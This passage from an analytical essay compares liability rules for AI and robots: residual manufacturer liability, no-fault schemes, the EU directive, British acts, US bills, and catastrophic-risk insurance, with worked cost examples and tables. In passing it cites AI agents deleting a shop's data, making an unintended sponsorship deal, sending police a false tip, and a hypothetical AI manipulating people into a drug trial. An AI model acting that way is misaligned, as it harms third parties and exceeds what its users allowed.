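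A contract term or an approval prompt can reduce harm if it gives users information or a choice they can act on. The company can check its records to see whether a prompt does this. If landlords approve 999 of every 1,000 requests from an agent within two seconds, the company has good evidence that they aren't reading the requests.

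## Rules that move more of the cost to developers

An approval prompt that nobody reads can end a company's liability without preventing any harm. Other rules would make the company pay even when it did nothing wrong. A useful way to test any of these rules is to apply it to a system that acted lawfully but unexpectedly, and ask what the developer would pay and what would happen to the person whom the police charged or the insurers held responsible for the accident.

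In the earlier example of driverless taxis that brake hard, the company makes a worthwhile $600,000 change to its software only if it bears more than two thirds of other people's losses from 50 crashes a year. Under a fault rule that always makes the driver behind liable, the company bears none of those losses.

### Manufacturer residual liability

In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose a rule they call manufacturer residual liability. The manufacturer would pay whenever a robot's decision causes an accident and neither the robot's operator nor the victim was careless. The victim would not have to prove a defect. A careless operator or victim would still bear the loss. They designed the rule for robots with a human operator, but the part about victims could apply equally to a driverless car.

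In the delivery example, suppose the cyclist had kept a proper distance but swerved into the pedestrian anyway. Nobody would owe the pedestrian anything under a fault rule, but under residual liability the robotics company would pay for the broken wrist and the cyclist would pay nothing.

The rule mainly aims to encourage safety research, because courts can rarely tell how much research a company should have done. In the model, the expected harm is inversely proportional to what the manufacturer spends on research. Suppose that spending r million dollars leaves 100/r million dollars of harm. A manufacturer that pays for all the harm has this total cost, in millions:

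Cost = r + 100/r

The cost is lowest when r is 10, which leaves $10 million of harm. That is also the best result for society.

But the manufacturer pays for all the harm only if everyone else is careful. In the model they are, because anyone careless would have to pay for the accident, but real drivers often follow too closely. If people were careless in three quarters of the accidents, the manufacturer would pay for only a quarter of the harm. It would then spend $5 million and leave $20 million of harm, so the total cost would be $25 million instead of $20 million.

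The same thing can happen with the taxis. If the driver behind was careless in 30 of the 50 crashes, the company bears 40% of the losses and doesn't change its software. Those 30 drivers pay as they do now, so residual liability helps most the people who were charged with nothing.

Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to build robots that record evidence of other people's carelessness, which they consider an advantage. But every robotaxi could then film the drivers behind it and keep any footage of them following too closely. On the other hand, the company's own carelessness would no longer matter under this rule, so its studies of near misses would not help a victim win. Companies would therefore lose one of their strongest reasons not to do such studies, at least if the new rule replaces negligence claims against them.

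Careful users and victims would not have to pay for accidents, so they would have too little reason to limit their activity. Guerra and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could charge users for each mile driven or each operation performed, enough to cover the expected liability. Manufacturers could not charge a cyclist who has no contract with them. Guerra and colleagues accept this gap because they think the manufacturer's research and the amount of use matter more.

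The manufacturer would also remain liable for old robots, which would give it a reason to update them or to lease them instead of selling them. A manufacturer that has gone out of business has no such reason, so Guerra and colleagues would let inspectors ban dangerous old models.

### No-fault schemes and payments to the state

Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, two American law professors, would replace lawsuits over highly automated vehicles with a plan they call manufacturer enterprise responsibility. Rabin told the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, that the plan is modeled on workers' compensation, which pays injured employees without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault. He thinks fully automated vehicles will be too complex and change too often for tort law to handle. The scheme would have to be national. Tracing injuries to manufacturers would encourage safety. Rabin expects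 ordinary driver negligence to remain important while cars are only partly automated.

Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* sketches a federal statute of the same type for physical injuries. Officials would award benefits from a fixed schedule, and victims could not bring state tort claims for injuries the statute covers. The statute would apply only to AI products that meet certain conditions, one of which is that liability cannot make consumers more careful. One reason liability may not make them more careful is that health and disability insurers do not charge people more for using risky AI products.

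If such a scheme covered everyone hurt in a crash with an automated vehicle, it would no longer matter whom the police had charged. The taxi company would pay something for all 50 crashes. Benefits that covered 60% of the losses would be too low to make the company change its software, while 70% would be just enough. If the scheme left out damage to cars, the company's share of the losses could easily fall below two thirds.

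Shavell's proposal for roads on which every car drives itself would go further, by making each side strictly liable and having it pay the damages to the state. In the earlier example, two cars collide and each side loses $25,000. Each would bear its own loss and pay another $25,000 to the state, so each would face the full $50,000 cost of the accident. Together they would bear $100,000 for a $50,000 loss, which good incentives can require, and the state would keep the extra $50,000.

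Guerra and colleagues object that victims would get no compensation from the payments and would have no reason to sue. Victims could buy insurance, and because driverless cars record their collisions, the state might collect without a lawsuit. But a company that owes money for every crash would have a reason not to report small ones. On roads that people still share with automated cars, a person driving behind one would need to face a similar payment to have enough reason to keep a safe distance.

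### The business that puts people and AI together

Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, instead proposes holding a business that combines human and AI decisions liable if it organized their cooperation carelessly. Victims can usually identify the business more easily than the employee who worked with the software, and the business usually has more money. Under German law, an employer pays for harm done by its staff only if it was itself at fault, although courts presume that it was. French law is stricter on employers.

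Mayrhofer uses psychological research to work out what such a business should do. A hospital, for example, could have doctors write down their own reading of a scan before they see the software's. It could also show them advice from more than one system, tell them how often each is wrong, and teach them why they and the software might disagree.

Some of these measures can backfire. Doctors may become complacent after using a reliable system, or distrust it too much after seeing it make mistakes. The effects also depend on the task. Mayrhofer cites a study of school boards' decisions about employing teachers, which found no evidence that people relied too heavily on the algorithm. A court therefore cannot apply one checklist to every workplace. Mayrhofer would expect more of wealthy market leaders than of small firms, for whom the same measure is a greater burden.

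This approach would have suited the Uber crash, since Uber had cut its test crews to one person and rarely reviewed the cabin recordings. It moves attention from the distracted supervisor to the company that could have predicted the distraction. But it is still a fault rule, so a hospital that takes every reasonable measure owes nothing for the errors that remain, and the developer that sold it the software is liable only under some other rule.

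### The European directive and the problem of "defect"

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software, placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Robots on the streets by that date remain subject to the 1985 directive.

The victim must still show that the product was defective, which means that it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. But the new directive makes this easier to prove:

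- If the victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use or broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect is likely.

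The company can rebut each presumption, but the first would make losing evidence less useful to it. In the Florida case, the judge refused to treat the defect as proved after Tesla failed to produce its crash data. A European court would start by presuming a defect if a company did not produce data the court had ordered it to disclose.

When a robot stops lawfully but unexpectedly, the result depends on why it stopped. A robot that brakes for nothing may have obviously malfunctioned, but one that brakes for a child behind a hedge has not. In the second case, the injured pedestrian would have to argue that people are entitled to expect a gentler stop or an earlier warning. If the court agrees, the company must pay the pedestrian's whole loss despite the cyclist's carelessness, though it may then seek a contribution from the cyclist. This improves on a rule that makes only the nearest person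 liable.

If the court disagrees, the company pays nothing. To decide, the court will probably compare the robot with other possible designs, much as it would in a negligence case. Buiten and colleagues note that some lawyers have long considered the 1985 directive effectively a fault rule for this reason. The new directive also keeps a defense for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove it.

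The directive covers death, injury, and damage to personal property and data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Heyneman with the Davos sponsorship. It also excludes data used for professional purposes, so it would not help the shop in the mock-juror experiment whose business data an agent deleted.

A second directive would have made fault easier to prove in claims involving AI. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and announced its withdrawal in February 2025. Mayrhofer points out that its recitals excluded cases where a person acted on an AI system's advice, although victims in those cases also struggle to find out what went wrong. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) reports renewed calls for such a law and interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the directive's withdrawal.

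American scholars are debating whether a stricter definition of "defect" would go too far. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, argues that the strict rule for products that depart from their maker's intentions can make AI developers liable for any crash. Developers often write safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash", so any crash departs from what they intended. Geistfeld calls this liability a "perfection tax".

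Suppose drivers cause 100 crashes a year for which a carmaker owes nothing. The carmaker adds automatic braking, which prevents 90 of them. If courts treat the other ten as malfunctions, the carmaker pays for ten crashes and would have saved money by leaving the braking out. This happens because liability starts only when the company adds a safety measure. A carmaker that already paid for all 100 crashes would cut its crash costs by 90% by adding the braking.

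Geistfeld would instead ask whether the safety measure performed more dangerously than consumers expect, since adequately warned consumers do not expect perfection. This test works reasonably well for people who buy the product. It is harder to apply to a cyclist who has never seen the warning, and a developer should not be able to lower the cyclist's expectations by printing a warning in the grocery chain's manual.

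### Britain and California

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals mainly with who is responsible for the driving. Every authorized self-driving vehicle must have an Authorised Self-Driving Entity, a company that answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. *Embodied AI* (2025) recommends that policymakers define similar roles for other robots. In 2025 the government set a target of bringing the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

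The person in the driver's seat, the "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. The immunity ends if they fail to take over in time after the vehicle signals them to. It does not cover supervised automation, so a British driver in McGee's position could not rely on it. A driver who runs into the back of a self-driving car has no immunity either, and can be prosecuted even if the car's stop was hard to anticipate.

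An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. If an insured self-driving vehicle causes or partly causes an accident, its insurer pays the victim whether or not anyone was at fault. The insurer might therefore have to pay when a hard stop contributes to a crash, though a victim's own carelessness still reduces the award. The insurer can recover the money from the manufacturer only if the manufacturer would have been liable to the victim. The manufacturer of a car with no defect therefore bears the cost of such crashes only indirectly, if insurers charge more to cover that model.

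California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy, in force since January, helps less in these cases. A developer whose car stopped lawfully can argue that it took reasonable care, so it does not need the defense that the ban removes. The ban matters more when an agent deletes somebody's files. English courts may reach the same result without a statute. *AI liability enters the real world*, an article by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, concludes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's analysis that judges are unlikely to accept the argument that "the AI did it".

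### Bills in Congress and model laws

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of several American proposals that directly concern AI models and agents. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs published the sponsors' outline on November 19, 2026, as *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. On December 4, the act was still a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

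The bill's effect on cases where no one is to blame would depend on whose intention counts. No one intended Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, so Anthropic would be liable for any harm it caused. The user did not intend the Davos sponsorship, but the developer might say that it built its agent to make deals. The engineers did intend a hard stop for a hidden pedestrian. If the developer's intention counts, the bill would cover an agent that goes wrong but not one that works as designed and surprises the people nearby.

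In *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Wu (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan released another draft in October, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written a model bill that would hold developers strictly liable and exempt deployers and users. A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version. The bill would also void contracts that make customers reimburse the developer, as Colorado's new law generally does in discrimination cases. A companion bill would treat the most powerful models as products. Tsalidis (2026) argues in its findings that developers use contracts to push liability onto businesses that have little ability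 to test the underlying model.

Exempting deployers completely would be a mistake in the apartment example. The smart-home company chose the agent's permissions and could have prevented the flood with a single rule. If only the model's developer could be liable, the smart-home company would have no reason to write that rule.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes keeping negligence as the main rule but adding a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability. Courts would also recognize a duty of care when a model causes financial or emotional harm by behaving much like a serious human wrongdoer. This duty would help people harmed by an agent that lies or steals, but it would do little for those harmed by conduct that would be lawful for a human.

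The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would instead move liability away from developers. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. According to VentureBeat's *Senators RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, developers would gain protection from lawsuits over professional use of their systems if they published information about training data, testing, instructions to the model and known failures. They would have to update this information within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a flaw. A developer that missed the deadline or acted recklessly would lose the protection. Doctors and lawyers would remain liable to their patients and clients.

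Doctors are better able to check software than most users, and honest information about its failures would help them. But the shield rewards a developer for describing a flaw even if the developer doesn't fix it. In the earlier scan example, publishing the software's overall error rate might satisfy the bill, while the $100,000 feature that marks the doubtful scans would prevent far more harm. The shielded developer would owe nothing whether or not it added the feature, and the doctor would pay for the missed illnesses.

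### Careless bystanders and slower adoption

If developers always pay, people nearby may take less care. In Talley's model, they take no care under strict liability with no defense. Real cyclists and drivers also care about their own safety, but a driver in a large car has less to fear from a small car ahead.

Courts usually reduce or refuse compensation when the victim was careless. This preserves the victim's incentive to take care but weakens the developer's, as in the example of the 30 careless drivers. Shavell's idea of paying the state suggests a compromise. If a driver with a $30,000 loss was 60% at fault, the company could pay $12,000 to the driver and $18,000 into a public fund. The driver would still bear $18,000 of the loss, while the company would pay the full $30,000. Courts would still have to measure the driver's fault, but the company would no longer save money by shifting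 blame onto the driver.

A more serious objection is that higher costs could delay safer technology. In Dawid and Muehlheusser's model, described earlier, strict liability slowed the spread of driverless cars.

The extra cost may be modest for driverless taxis. Since one driver is usually at fault when two vehicles collide, the average human driver is probably at fault in at least two of the 4.06 crashes per million miles that Teoh and colleagues counted. Even if Waymo had to pay for all 1.28 of its crashes per million miles, it would pay for fewer than the average driver is at fault for. This comparison favors Waymo somewhat, because its cars drove more on slow streets, but it suggests strict liability would not make a safe fleet uninsurable.

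The objection is stronger for general-purpose AI models. A developer may earn a few cents from a request that ends in a million-dollar loss, and it cannot easily charge risky users more if it doesn't know what they are doing. Many of the benefits go to people who never pay the developer. A strict rule for every kind of harm could lead developers to withdraw useful services, so it makes sense to begin with physical injuries and with actions that affect third parties.

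### Losses too large to pay

Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, study a company that chooses how much autonomy to give a product and how much to invest in safety. Autonomy leads to ordinary accidents and creates a small risk of a disaster too large for the company to cover. No liability rule can make a company pay more than it has, so the company ignores most of the cost of a disaster and gives the product too much autonomy. Chen and Hua find that charging the company more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can correct this and make society better off, even if the company then does less research.

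Suppose a product causes $40 million of ordinary harm in a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $50 billion disaster that year. The expected harm from disasters is $50 million, but the company can pay at most $5 billion, so its expected payment for a disaster is only $5 million.

| Yearly amounts | Harm to society | Company pays if damages equal harm | Company pays if ordinary damages are higher |
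|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accidents | $40 million | $40 million | $85 million |
| Disaster | $50 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Total | $90 million | $45 million | $90 million |
| Saved by halving both risks | $45 million | $22.5 million | $45 million |
| Saved by halving only the risk of disaster | $25 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |

Raising the damages for ordinary accidents to a little more than twice the harm makes the company face the right total liability, so it limits autonomy correctly and invests the right amount in research that reduces both risks together. But this does not improve the last row, where research reduces only the risk of disaster. If a program costs $10 million a year and halves that risk, society gains $15 million but the company loses $7.5 million. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua conclude that liability alone cannot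 produce the best result in this case, and that regulation to limit extreme risks can do better.

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* suggests using punitive damages to reach these risks. If an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, the company would pay for the risk as well as the harm. One of its examples is an AI system that manipulates people into joining a dangerous drug trial. This would reward research on preventing disasters, provided that warning incidents happen first and that courts can estimate how close each one came to catastrophe, which would be difficult for a jury.

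Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, bases a proposal on American nuclear law, which requires plant operators to carry insurance and to contribute to a shared pool after a large accident. Trout would make developers of the most advanced AI models strictly liable for catastrophic but insurable events, up to a limit, and require them to buy insurance. An insurer with billions at stake would have good reason to inspect a developer's work and charge more for risky systems. But insurers have little experience to draw on in pricing an AI catastrophe, and victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above the limit.

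Regulators can act before anyone is hurt. Lawfare gives the example of drugs and medical devices. Officials review evidence about their risks and benefits before they are sold, and product liability also applies. A reviewer could examine a fleet's hard stops in the same way, without waiting for a victim who can afford to sue. But a company may do only what the reviewer requires, so liability for any remaining harm is still useful.

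The table compares the main rules for a system that acted lawfully but unexpectedly. "Human care" covers users, supervisors and people nearby.

| Rule | Developer care | Human care | Compensation | Reward for mere blamelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault rule | Only the kinds courts check | Strong for risks people understand | None if nobody was careless | High |
| Manufacturer residual liability | Strong if other people are careful | Strong | Full for careful victims | Remains when someone else is at fault |
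| No-fault scheme | Depends on how much of the loss it covers | Weaker | Broad but usually partial | Low |
| Strict liability to the state | Strong | Strong if everyone involved must pay | Only from victims' own insurance | Low |
| Mayrhofer's enterprise liability | Mostly indirect, through customers | Better training and organization | From a careless business | High for developers |
| Revised EU directive | Strong where courts find a defect | Victims' carelessness still counts | Good for injuries, none for purely financial loss | Moderate |
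| British acts of 2018 and 2024 | Mainly through the regulator and premiums | Users lose the threat of prosecution | Insurer pays without proof of fault | Moderate |
| California's ban on the autonomy defense | Little change | Little change | Easier only where a company blames its AI | High |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Strong for unintended actions | Depends on any defense for carelessness | Third parties could claim from the developer | Remains for actions the developer intended |
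| RISE Act | Encourages disclosure more than repair | Strong for professionals | From the professional | High |
| Damages above actual harm | Strong, except for research aimed only at disasters | Weaker without a defense for carelessness | Limited by what the company can pay | Low if liability is strict |
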